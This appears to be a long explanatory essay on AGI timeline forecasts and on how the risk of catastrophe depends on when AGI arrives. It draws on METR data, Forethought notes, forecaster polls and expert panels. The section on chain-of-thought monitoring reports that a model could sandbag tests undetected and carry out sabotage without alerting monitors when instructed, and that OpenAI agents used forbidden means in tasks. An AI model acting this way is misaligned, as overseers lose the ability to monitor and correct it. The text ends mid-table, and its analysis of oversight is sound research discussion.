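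Forecasters also disagree about how far to trust trends in the length of tasks that AI can complete. METR, a research organisation, measures task length by how long a skilled person would take. In May 2026 it reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks of about 3.1 hours with 80% reliability. In April, Kokotajlo had estimated that task length was doubling every four months, and that an automated coder would have to handle tasks of about a year. A working year is roughly 2,000 hours, so AI would need a little over nine more doublings. These would take until mid-2029 at four months each, or late 2031 at seven months each. Kokotajlo's own median forecast in April was mid-2028, earlier than either date, partly because he expects the doublings to speed up.

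Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that this method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows how long a task an AI must be able to complete to count as an automated coder, or whether any finite length is enough. Kokotajlo had set the threshold at three years, but lowered it to one after seeing how capable Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was.

In August the group therefore added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers were working twice as fast as they would without AI, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. At that rate, the gain would grow from 1 to 19 in just over four doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028.

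The result depends heavily on the starting estimate of how much AI speeds up work. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up in an internal survey, which would bring the date forward to autumn 2027. A METR study found at most a 1.2-fold speed-up, which would move the date back to spring 2029, although METR thinks that people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The group's methods gave similar dates, but they all assume that a recent trend will continue until AI replaces programmers.

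A larger disagreement is over whether AI will speed up AI research. If AI systems can do the work of researchers, they can help build better systems, which can do that work even better. METR estimated in late 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's contribution alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Kokotajlo's model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. Most of the group's simple extrapolations then put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

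METR's estimate covers one company, and METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. AI Futures published quickly and warns that its modelling may contain errors. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that forecasts should move earlier, but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

The feedback may not keep strengthening. Researchers must choose which experiments to run and come up with new ideas, as well as write code. If good judgement is what limits progress, automating the coding will help only up to a point, and further advances may become harder to find. Much recent progress has been in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer and a system can learn from many attempts. Few jobs allow such quick and reliable checks. In the Cybernews survey, 52% of researchers thought AGI would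 require a fundamental breakthrough, while 19% thought current methods were enough.

Shortages of chips and electricity could slow progress too. Companies increased the computing power available for AI partly by spending more and by redirecting chip production from other uses, and they can't do either indefinitely. 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, says the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model gives later dates because it accounts for power shortages, slow data-centre construction and limited chip supply. Progress could still be faster if AI researchers find ways to get more out of existing chips, because software might then keep improving while construction lags.

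People who expected rapid AI progress have recently made the more accurate forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts had also been too cautious, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* likewise found that AI had exceeded most panellists' near-term expectations on benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability). In the institute's spring survey, the median expert expected AI to handle 3.4-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR had already reported a figure of 3.1 hours.

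This record is a good reason to suspect that the expert panel's AGI dates are too late, but it isn't enough to estimate by how much. Someone could underestimate benchmark scores and still be right that AGI requires abilities that the benchmarks don't measure. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects AGI soon, but even he has named continuous learning, memory and reliable reasoning as unsolved problems.

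### How the forecasts moved in 2025 and 2026

The AI Futures Project became widely known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027. Many readers took the title as a prediction, although Kokotajlo later said that the group's timelines were already longer when it came out. In December 2025 the group moved its dates later, with a new model that put the automated coder at May 2031 and superintelligence at July 2034. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quotes Kokotajlo's revised estimate as "around 2030".

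Within months, the group reversed direction and moved its forecasts earlier. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues attributed this mainly to faster growth in METR's measurements and to the performance of new models. In August, Kokotajlo's median moved earlier by about another half-year. The largest change came in November, when Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. The METR report was the main reason for the November change, so a substantial correction to it could move the dates later again.

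Hassabis's estimates moved earlier over the same period. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), in December 2025 he thought AGI could be five to ten years away. In May 2026 he suggested around 2030, and that autumn he suggested 2028 or 2029. He acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to get governments and the public to take the technology seriously, so his public statements may not be purely forecasts.

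Forecasters at opposite ends of the debate have sometimes moved towards each other. Ord notes that between 2023 and early 2026, Kokotajlo pushed back his forecast for AI that could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, brought his forward. Erdil's median estimate for the full automation of remote work was still 2045.

Superforecasters' forecasts also appear to have moved earlier. Those who assessed Carlsmith's premises in 2023 gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070, whereas the 2026 panel's medians imply about a 40% chance by 2047. The two panels had different members and used different definitions, which may account for some of this 23-year shift.

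Lifland's views have shifted about as far as the worked example supposed. In his 2022 table, he put the chance of AGI before 2030 at 9%, while the group later put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. The comparison is rough because the 2022 table defined AGI differently.

### Using the same milestone for timeline and risk

Any timeline combined with a conditional risk must use the same milestone as that risk, which is why figures for APS systems and AGI should not be mixed. Suppose someone thinks there would be a 30% chance of existential catastrophe if AI became capable of taking over the world. Ord gives about a 20% chance of reaching nearly the same milestone within five years, so her total risk from AI that arrives in that period is 0.20 × 0.30 = 6%. If she instead used Metaculus's date for weakly general AI, she would multiply 30% by the 50% chance of arrival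 by February 2028 and get 15%. Her estimate would be two and a half times as high and cover a much shorter period, even though a system could pass the Metaculus tests without being able to take over the world.

Using the expert panel's estimate of roughly 20% by 2039 would instead make her total too low, because the panel's definition requires AI to be on sale, affordable and better than strong professionals in every desk job. A company could develop a system capable of takeover but use it only internally, or a system could be dangerous despite being poor at some occupations.

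When the only available forecast is for a different milestone, she also needs to estimate how likely that milestone is to lead to the one she cares about. Lifland's August forecast gave a 50% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. If that happened, she might put the chance of AI capable of takeover by 2035 at 60%. Multiplying 50%, 60% and her 30% conditional risk gives 9%. She would then add the risk from cases where the automated coder arrives later but AI still becomes capable of takeover by 2035.

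## Why risk might be higher or lower if AGI arrives soon

Someone who shifts probability from later to earlier arrival should change their estimate of total long-run risk only if they think early AGI is more or less dangerous than later AGI. The arrival date matters only because other things change over the years: how well researchers can control AI, how quickly AI improves once it reaches human level, how the systems learn, and who builds them.

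*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from the Oxford research institute Forethought, compares three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Forethought describes it as a rough research note. Fully automating AI research is slightly different from reaching AGI, since an AI could do all of a lab's research but be poor at some other professions.

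| | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2035 | By the end of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | One of today's leading US firms | Probably the US, perhaps through a new firm or a government project; possibly China | The US and China about equally likely |
| Progress after automation | Fast, mainly through software | Probably slower | Probably slower still |
| State of society | Little AI use outside the software industry, no binding treaties | About ten years' experience with AI at least as good as that of early 2026 | AI long established throughout the economy |
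| Safety work | Plenty of money but little time to spend it | Eight more years of research | Eighteen more years of research |

Forethought thinks the risk of AI takeover is quite likely lower in scenarios where AGI arrives later, but it doesn't estimate the probability of takeover for each arrival date. Its conclusion depends on several mechanisms, some of which make early AGI safer.

### Why early AGI probably means a fast takeoff

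AI can help improve AI by writing better software (including better training methods), designing better chips or, with robots, building more chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares how long each takes to improve AI. Training a new model takes about three months. Getting a new chip design into factories and producing a stock of chips takes many months, and building a new factory takes years. Software is also likely to be the first of the three that AI automates, because the work is entirely virtual and AI firms can collect training data from their own staff. Much of the knowledge needed to design chips is held by other companies, where experienced staff teach it to new staff, and producing chips requires advanced robots.

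If AI can improve very quickly through software alone, AGI can arrive early and takeoff will be fast, because nobody has to wait for factories. If AI needs many more and better chips, both AGI and each step after it will take longer. Similarly, when improvements are easy to find, researchers reach AGI sooner, and AI systems that continue the research also reach superintelligence sooner.

In either case, easy progress causes both the early date and the fast takeoff, so the early date isn't what makes the takeoff fast. Someone who learns that AGI is near should therefore expect a faster takeoff, but delaying AGI by law would not automatically slow the takeoff.

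Whether software alone is enough depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Once AI does the research, doubling its efficiency also doubles the research it can do each month. The next doubling of efficiency requires 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last one, so

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2

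If *r* is 1, every doubling takes equally long. Forethought uses an estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the one before, and the seventh takes half as long as the first. At 0.4, the second doubling takes nearly three times as long as the first, so the acceleration fades. Forethought puts the chance that software improvements alone would keep accelerating progress at about 50%. The chance rises to 75% if AI also improves chip design and to 90% if it also expands chip production. These figures leave out obstacles such as regulation and war.

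Forecasts of takeoff speed are similarly uncertain. Early AGI makes a fast takeoff more likely, but not certain. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, Tom Davidson of Forethought estimated in March 2025 that AI would most likely make three years' worth of progress in one year, and possibly ten. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within one year and a 60% chance within three, which leaves a 40% chance of a longer takeoff.

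### What early arrival takes away

If AGI arrives soon, there will be less time for safety research. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much of this research, has grown by about 10–25% a year. If that growth continued after 2027, the community would be two to six times as large by 2035 and roughly 6 to 56 times as large by 2045. Growth could stall, and a larger field does not guarantee a solution. Extra years make the most difference if alignment is too hard to solve by 2027 but researchers could solve it later by building on one another's results. They make little difference if alignment is easy, or if it is so hard that eighteen more years would not be enough.

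A fast takeoff would also make it harder to use weaker AI to control stronger AI. Suppose a lab has tested a model for three months and judged it safe. The lab can use that model to grade the next model's answers during training, monitor it for suspicious behaviour, protect important computer systems and help with alignment research. Once the next model has passed its own tests, it can help check its successor. This method fails if the stronger model is so much more capable that the weaker one can't interpret its behaviour.

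At the historical pace of progress, a lab that tests a model for three months falls three months behind the latest AI. If three years of progress took only one year, the same tests would leave the model nine months' worth of progress behind, and if ten years of progress took one, two and a half years' worth. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* warns that initially adequate safeguards and rules could quickly become insufficient.

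The lab could keep up if AI accelerated safety work as much as everything else, or if the lab stopped development until it had finished its tests. But some safety work is hard to accelerate because researchers have to wait to see how a system behaves in use. This is probably the strongest reason to expect more risk from early AGI, though it applies only if takeoff is fast.

Governments would also be less prepared. Forethought expects a slower takeoff to give them more warning and more time to plan a response with the help of AI that is still under control. It thinks this would help most with problems that nearly everyone would want to solve if warned, such as engineered pandemics. It is less sure about the effects of AI spreading through society before AGI. AI could help officials make better decisions and improve defences against disease, but it could also spread misinformation and help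 more people make biological weapons. Forethought weakly expects the benefits to be larger. Extra years reduce risk only if governments use them, so this is a weaker reason to fear early arrival than the loss of time for testing.

Competition raises risk when a firm thinks that a few weeks of extra testing would let a rival win. It also leads firms to invest more, which brings AGI closer, so early AGI and hurried testing often have the same cause. But if AGI arrives later, competition between states might just replace competition between firms. In one of the Forethought note's two sets of estimates, the US has a 95% chance of beating China to AGI in the 2027 scenario, 80% in the 2035 scenario and 50% in the 2045 scenario. A country that is level with its rival has more reason to fear a short delay than one that is far ahead. Unless the two countries have reached an agreement by then, competition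 therefore gives little reason to expect AGI to be much safer in 2045.

### Which routes to success need time

Lifland's three routes to a good outcome show how much these mechanisms depend on the difficulty of alignment. Time matters least on the easy route, where common-sense precautions are enough, though he thinks AGI arriving early might raise the risk a little even there.

Technical work on alignment would probably use weaker AI systems to help align stronger ones, and a later arrival of AGI would give the safety field time to grow. But elifland noted that, under some assumptions, a longer wait for AGI could leave researchers less time with strong systems. Ten more years of studying weak models might teach them less than one more year with models near human level.

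The remaining route adds a slowdown, in which governments and firms would hold AI for a long time at a level where it is useful for alignment research but too weak to cause an existential catastrophe. Lifland is unsure whether AGI arriving later would help here, but guesses that it would slightly, because it would probably bring more *warning shots*, meaning accidents that alarm people without ending in catastrophe.

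His conditional risks of 60% for AGI in 2025–2030 and 45% for AGI after 2060 imply a 40% chance of success if AGI arrives early and 55% if it arrives late. If the easy route contributes 10 percentage points in both cases, the two harder routes contribute 30 points for early AGI and 45 for late AGI. The harder routes would then be 1.5 times as likely to succeed with late AGI, while his overall risk is only a quarter lower.

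### Whether today's kind of AI is unusually safe

AGI that arrives by 2027 would almost certainly descend from today's language models, whereas by 2045 researchers may have replaced them with something quite different. Developers train today's models on enormous amounts of human writing, so the models learn a great deal about what people value before their later training begins. Forethought considers this the most convincing reason to think that takeover risk might be lower if AGI arrives early. It contrasts these models with a hypothetical system that learns from scratch to win strategy games such as StarCraft, which would know how to compete but know very little about human values, and would be harder to train to act on them.

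If later AGI is more likely to be of an unfamiliar kind, the added risk could cancel the benefits of waiting. Suppose the risk from AGI of today's kind is 20%, and the risk from AGI of an unfamiliar kind is 40%. If AGI in 2027 has a 90% chance of being of today's kind, its risk is 22% (0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 40%). If AGI in 2045 has only a 40% chance of being of today's kind, its risk is 32%. Eighteen more years of safety research would have to reduce both kinds of risk by almost a third to bring the 2045 figure down to 22%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows whether an unfamiliar kind of AGI would be more dangerous, or by how much.

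A system can also understand human values without acting on them, as a successful swindler does. Developers now train language models partly by letting them try tasks repeatedly and rewarding success, which makes the models somewhat more like the StarCraft player. The hacking by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 showed that models like today's will sometimes use forbidden means to complete a task.

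Another safety advantage of current models has been that they write out their reasoning in words before they act. People, or other AI systems, can read this *chain of thought* and look for signs of bad intentions. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that in mid-2025 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues helped write a paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile". OpenAI's next major model weakened this kind of monitoring.

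OpenAI released that model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. It was also much less likely than Sol to take harmful actions, such as making unauthorised transactions or destroying data, in realistic office and browsing tests.

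But Astra is harder to monitor. It is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's monitors. The Stack quotes OpenAI's finding that monitoring worked significantly less well for Astra than for Sol at most output lengths. Forkast reports that a measure of how well the model can control its own chain of thought rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra. This increase is bad for oversight, although Forkast describes it as an improvement, because a model with more control over what it writes can leave out more of what a monitor needs to see.

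OpenAI points out that most of the evidence comes from tests in which it told Astra to evade its monitors, and it found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text. Even so, if the monitors in the coding simulation relied partly on Astra's written reasoning, some of the fall in flags could have come from Astra revealing less. The tests of harmful actions are more reassuring about everyday behaviour, because testers can see whether a model has deleted a file, but less so about a model that behaves well only while it expects someone to check.

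The reason for the decline is disputed. Forkast attributes the less readable reasoning to Astra's design, which runs information repeatedly through the same parts of the network before the model writes anything. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were less worried about Astra than about other companies adopting the design and taking it further, until nobody could follow how a model reasons. Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning readable.

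The behaviour of current models has improved, but one of the main ways of checking it has become less reliable, a risk described in the 2025 paper. This weakens the claim that AGI of today's kind would be unusually safe. It doesn't clearly make early AGI more dangerous relative to later AGI, because if the trend continues, systems built in 2035 will be even harder to monitor. A forecaster might reasonably raise her estimates of the risk given early AGI and the risk given later AGI by the same amount.

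### Fewer firms and more concentrated power

If AGI arrives soon, one of a few US firms will probably build it, and a few firms can reach an agreement more easily than dozens of firms and several governments. Forethought adds that many people in AI safety work for these firms or collaborate with them, so the firms are more likely to adopt their ideas. These people would have less influence over a government project, and even less over one in China.

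Safety-minded staff have limited influence. OpenAI's own senior researchers had publicly defended monitoring models' reasoning, yet the company released Astra, a model that made such monitoring harder. It did strengthen other protections, including monitoring of Astra's use of tools. Safety-minded people have also made competition worse. In the Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander recalls that people worried about AI in the early 2010s hoped that DeepMind, then the only large AI company, would proceed slowly and without rivals. Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 out of concern for safety, and the race those people had wanted to avoid began. The influence of safety-minded staff is therefore an advantage of early arrival, but probably a small one when it conflicts with a firm's wish to stay ahead.

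Having fewer developers also makes it easier for a small group to take control, which could be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition even if the AI fully obeys that group. One set of estimates in the Forethought note starts from the chance that the US or China gains a decisive advantage over every other country, then gives the chance that fewer than 20 people end up with nearly all of the world's resources. All the estimates assume that AI does not take over.

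| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US gains the advantage and a small group seizes power | 85% × 22% = 18.7% | 55% × 10% = 5.5% | 35% × 7% = 2.5% |
| China gains the advantage and a small group holds power | 10% × 50% = 5% | 30% × 50% = 15% | 50% × 50% = 25% |
| Total | 23.7% | 20.5% | 27.5% |

The total is lowest for 2035 because the danger of a coup in the US falls quickly at first, while the chance of Chinese dominance keeps rising. Forethought's own final figures are 24%, 20% and 25%. The inputs are guesses, and the contributors say that guessing on a different day could have changed the conclusions of the wider calculation that uses them. But the table shows that if AGI arrives later, the risk of AI takeover could fall while another existential risk rises.

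### Altman's case for short timelines and a slow takeoff

In his 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the best-known argument that early AGI could be safer. He compared short and long timelines to AGI, each with a slow or fast takeoff, and wrote that he and many colleagues thought a short timeline with a slow takeoff was safest. He reasoned that developers could coordinate more easily if AGI came soon, and that takeoff would probably be slower because there would be less of a *compute overhang*.

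A compute overhang is a stock of computing power that AI developers could use but don't yet. If everyone stopped AI research for ten years while chips kept improving, whoever resumed it could give a new system far more computing power almost at once, and that system might quickly go from harmless to dangerous. If developers instead always use nearly all the chips they can get, they have to wait for more before building a much stronger system.

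A slow takeoff in 2045 would give people more time both before and during takeoff than one in 2028. So Altman's preference for early AGI makes sense only if early arrival makes a slow takeoff considerably more likely and time during takeoff is worth more than time before it.

Alexander reconstructs the reasons for valuing the later time more. A safety researcher in the 1970s would have learned nothing useful from industrial robot arms, and a researcher who wants to stop AI from inventing superweapons will likewise learn more from systems that can almost invent them. A careful firm with a two-year lead should therefore stay ahead now and use up its lead by slowing down just before AI becomes dangerous. Moving fast might also bring the first frightening accident five years before superintelligence rather than five months, giving governments time to react.

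Alexander doubts each part of this plan. OpenAI's leads did not last, because rivals had comparable language models and image generators within months of its releases. The alignment researchers he spoke to already had more than enough to study. The plan also requires firms that have raced for years to become cautious at the most profitable moment. Meanwhile, moving fast immediately reduced the time to prepare. Forecasters on Metaculus had moved their date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, which left researchers eight years instead of twenty, although Alexander thinks the forecasters overreacted. He also argues that if OpenAI wanted society to adapt gradually, it would wait after each release until people had adjusted.

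Soares, in *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, objected that releasing a series of weaker systems would do little to smooth out the sudden change he expects. He also thought alignment research was so far behind that researchers would have many years of useful work to do on existing models even if AI stopped improving immediately. This contradicts the idea that they need stronger models soon.

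In the LessWrong thread *Sam Altman*, readers questioned whether OpenAI was following its own argument. One wrote that releasing ChatGPT had brought AGI closer while making coordination harder. Another pointed out that Altman wanted to avoid a buildup of unused computing power but was trying to raise money for chip factories, which would increase the supply. A third thought that very early AGI would still arrive with a large overhang, because in 2023 developers could spend far more on computing than they did. That objection is somewhat weaker now, because shortages of chips and power make further increases harder. But more efficient software could still produce a sudden jump in capabilities on the chips that firms already own.

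Altman's argument implies that late AGI would bring a faster takeoff, while Forethought expects a slower one. Both could be right, because they have different causes of delay in mind. If AGI comes late because it is hard to build, even though developers keep working and buying chips, there is no reason to expect a large overhang, and the steps beyond AGI will probably be hard too. If it comes late because governments banned the research while chips kept improving, it could arrive with a large overhang and take off quickly.

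Kokotajlo made much the same distinction in 2022, in the comment where he imagined North Korea building AGI after a long ban. He thought that world would be more dangerous because AGI would be cheaper to build, there would be more overhang, and takeoff would be faster. He was fairly confident that the risk was very high if AGI came soon, but very unsure how high it was if AGI came later.

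## What forecasters say about risk at different arrival dates

Kokotajlo quantified those views in Lifland's 2022 poll, giving a 90% chance of existential catastrophe if AGI arrived between 2025 and 2030 and a 50% chance if it arrived after 2060. About 40 people took part in the poll, which ran on both the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. Lifland knew of no earlier survey that had asked how risk varies with the date of AGI. Two respondents seem to have voted twice, and the figures below count each of them once.

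| AGI arrives | People answering | Median risk | Middle half of answers (approx.) | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 38 | 86% | 73–95% | 3–99% |
| 2025–2030 | 40 | 72% | 52–90% | 3–99% |
| 2030–2040 | 41 | 65% | 41–75% | 3–96% |
| 2040–2060 | 39 | 45% | 25–53% | 2–87% |
| After 2060 | 40 | 31% or 34% | 15–45% | 2–63% |

The last median depends on which vote counts for one of the double voters, who entered both 21% and 40%.

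Nearly all respondents thought later AGI would be safer. Of the 37 who estimated the risk for both 2025–2030 and after 2060, 35 gave a lower figure for the later period, and the typical respondent's later figure was a little under half the earlier one. Among the 31 who answered for all five periods, the median fell from 85% to about 34%, so the drop isn't due to different people answering for different periods.

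The respondents agreed much less about how high the risk was. Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, gave 12% for AGI in 2025–2030 and 4% for AGI after 2060. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, gave 6% and 4% for the same periods. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, gave 92% for 2025–2030 and 87% for 2040–2060. The estimate from a user called tamera fell from 67% to 10% for later arrival dates. A change in timelines would therefore affect tamera's estimate of total risk much more than Pope's. Two users thought later AGI would be more dangerous. One of them, matthew.vandermerwe, gave 36% for 2025–2030 and 63% for after 2060.

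Lifland's own risk estimates fell unusually little as the arrival date got later. His estimate for after 2060 was three quarters of his estimate for 2025–2030, and only four of the 37 respondents gave estimates that fell less or rose. His table of arrival dates therefore understates how much timelines would matter to most respondents. Combining his arrival probabilities with the poll's median conditional risks gives a total risk of about 48%, close to his own 50%. Raising the chance of AGI before 2030 from 9% to 50% then adds about 11 percentage points, compared with less than 5 using his own conditional risks.

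The poll can't show what AI experts in general believe. The respondents were volunteers from two forums whose users worry about AI more than most people do, and their answers appeared under their names, so later voters could see earlier answers. Lifland didn't define AGI in the question, and at least one reader asked what he meant by it. The answers also date from 2022, when AGI "before 2025" meant AGI with less than three years' notice. Some respondents may have been thinking about the length of the notice rather than the calendar year. If so, their answers for "2025–2030" no longer describe what they would say about AGI arriving in 2029.

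### Slow and rapid progress in the 2026 expert panel

A larger and more systematic source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the panel whose timelines put AGI around mid-century. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports answers the panel gave between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute described different amounts of AI progress by 2030 and asked for the risk in each case, but did not ask about arrival dates directly. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks, which is a higher standard than AGI because it includes physical work.

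The main outcome was an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. With slow progress, the median expert gave this a 0.08% chance by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. With rapid progress, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%.

The experts thought a world with rapid progress was five times as dangerous by 2100 as one with slow progress. That ratio partly reflects the chance that AGI never arrives in the slow world. The Forecasting Research Institute had found earlier that spring that the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance before 2100. If the chance in the slow world is between 50% and 80%, and all the danger comes from AGI, the 2% total implies a conditional risk of 2.5–4% for AGI that arrives after 2030. Early AGI would then still be two and a half to four times as dangerous as later AGI. The 2100 deadline explains some of the remaining gap, since AGI that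 arrived in 2090 would have only ten years to cause a catastrophe that counted.

In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller accidents to prompt protective laws before that happened. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

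The gap between the scenarios was much smaller for less extreme harms. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the median expert expected them to reach $46 billion in 2031 with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. That is a difference of about 50%, compared with 400% for the catastrophe. Many forecasters thought criminals would gain from AI either way, through deepfakes and personalised fraud. A catastrophe that kills hundreds of millions of people probably requires AI far more capable than an assistant.

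The experts also saw a political danger in rapid progress. Without assuming any particular pace of AI progress, they expected about two of the world's ten largest economies to count as authoritarian in 2040, as China and Russia do now. Assuming rapid progress, they gave roughly a 25% chance that four or more would be, which would mean at least two of today's eight largest democracies had become authoritarian. This bears on the fear that a small group could use early AGI to seize power, though such a change could be reversed and so is not an existential catastrophe in itself.

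The experts' estimates of AI risk depended on the speed of AI progress far more than their estimates of other risks did. Assuming rapid progress, they put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and the typical expert attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI. Assuming slow progress, the typical share attributed to AI was about 30%. Combined with a 2% risk from AI, that share implies a total risk of around 7%. The risk from everything except AI is then about 5% in both cases. This calculation is rough because it mixes medians from different questions. Some panellists would also reject the division between AI and other risks, because they thought AI would be involved in almost any future war or pandemic.

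Superforecasters gave much lower estimates of extinction than experts did, but they were at least as worried about a smaller disaster. For an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median superforecaster gave 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters and experts both gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031. That puts the chance by 2031 at about 18% for superforecasters and 16% for experts. Both groups thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

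If rapid progress has a 20% chance and slow progress 80%, the experts' figures imply a 3.6% total risk of the catastrophe by 2100. If each has a 50% chance, the total rises to 6%. The panel also considered a moderate scenario, in which the risk is presumably between the risks under slow and rapid progress.

The panellists estimated which scenario would best match reality. The institute at first reported their answers as the chances that each scenario would happen, but agreed to correct this after a commenter on *Introducing LEAP* pointed out the error. AI in 2030 might resemble the rapid scenario more than the others and still fall well short of the best humans at many tasks. Multiplying the probability that the rapid scenario is the best match by a 10% risk that assumes the scenario happens in full would therefore overstate the danger.

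### Whether timelines explain the disagreement about risk

The institute's 2022 tournament and 2026 panel used the same definition of catastrophe, so their forecasts can be compared. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* also includes two of the superforecasters' figures.

| Chance of an AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
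| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Panel experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Panel experts, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

For 2050 and 2100, the superforecasters' estimates look like those of experts who assume slow progress, and the tournament experts' estimates look like those of experts who assume rapid progress. This might suggest that the two groups disagreed mainly about timelines and would have agreed about risk if they had agreed about how fast AI would improve.

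The rest of the tournament's results don't support this. The participants most and least worried about AI gave surprisingly similar answers to 45 questions about shorter-term developments. Superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, a real difference but not one that could explain a sixfold gap in risk by 2100. (AI systems reached that standard in 2025, sooner than either group predicted.)

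People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The median expert across all the tournament's subjects put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, compared with 1% for the median superforecaster. Expecting AGI soon can't explain why someone is also more worried about nuclear weapons. A general tendency to believe or doubt predictions of disaster would explain it better.

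The choice of experts may have widened the gap between them and the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of superforecasters. One commenter on the announcement noted that 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. The tournament paid participants for persuading one another, but few changed their minds.

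Some readers thought the groups had failed to agree because they hadn't spent enough time on each other's arguments. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023 for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers, and 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the two sides argued on a private forum and in video calls, where each participant had to summarise an opponent's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

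Rosenberg and colleagues defined existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below 1 million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A future in which people live comfortably under permanent AI control would not count. The concerned participants' median estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so after seeing governments and the public respond to GPT-4.

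Both groups thought powerful AI, defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, was very likely by 2100. The median skeptic gave it a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%. Dividing each group's total risk by its chance of powerful AI gives a conditional risk of about 0.13% for skeptics and 23% for concerned participants. Almost all of the gap in their risk estimates therefore comes from different views of what happens once such AI exists.

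They might still have disagreed about how soon within the century it would arrive. Participants also estimated how their P(doom) would change if certain events occurred. Three of those events concern the speed of AI progress or how capable AI has become.

| Event | Chance it happens (concerned / skeptics) | Concerned group's risk (if it happens / if not) | Skeptics' risk (if it happens / if not) |
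|---|---|---|---|
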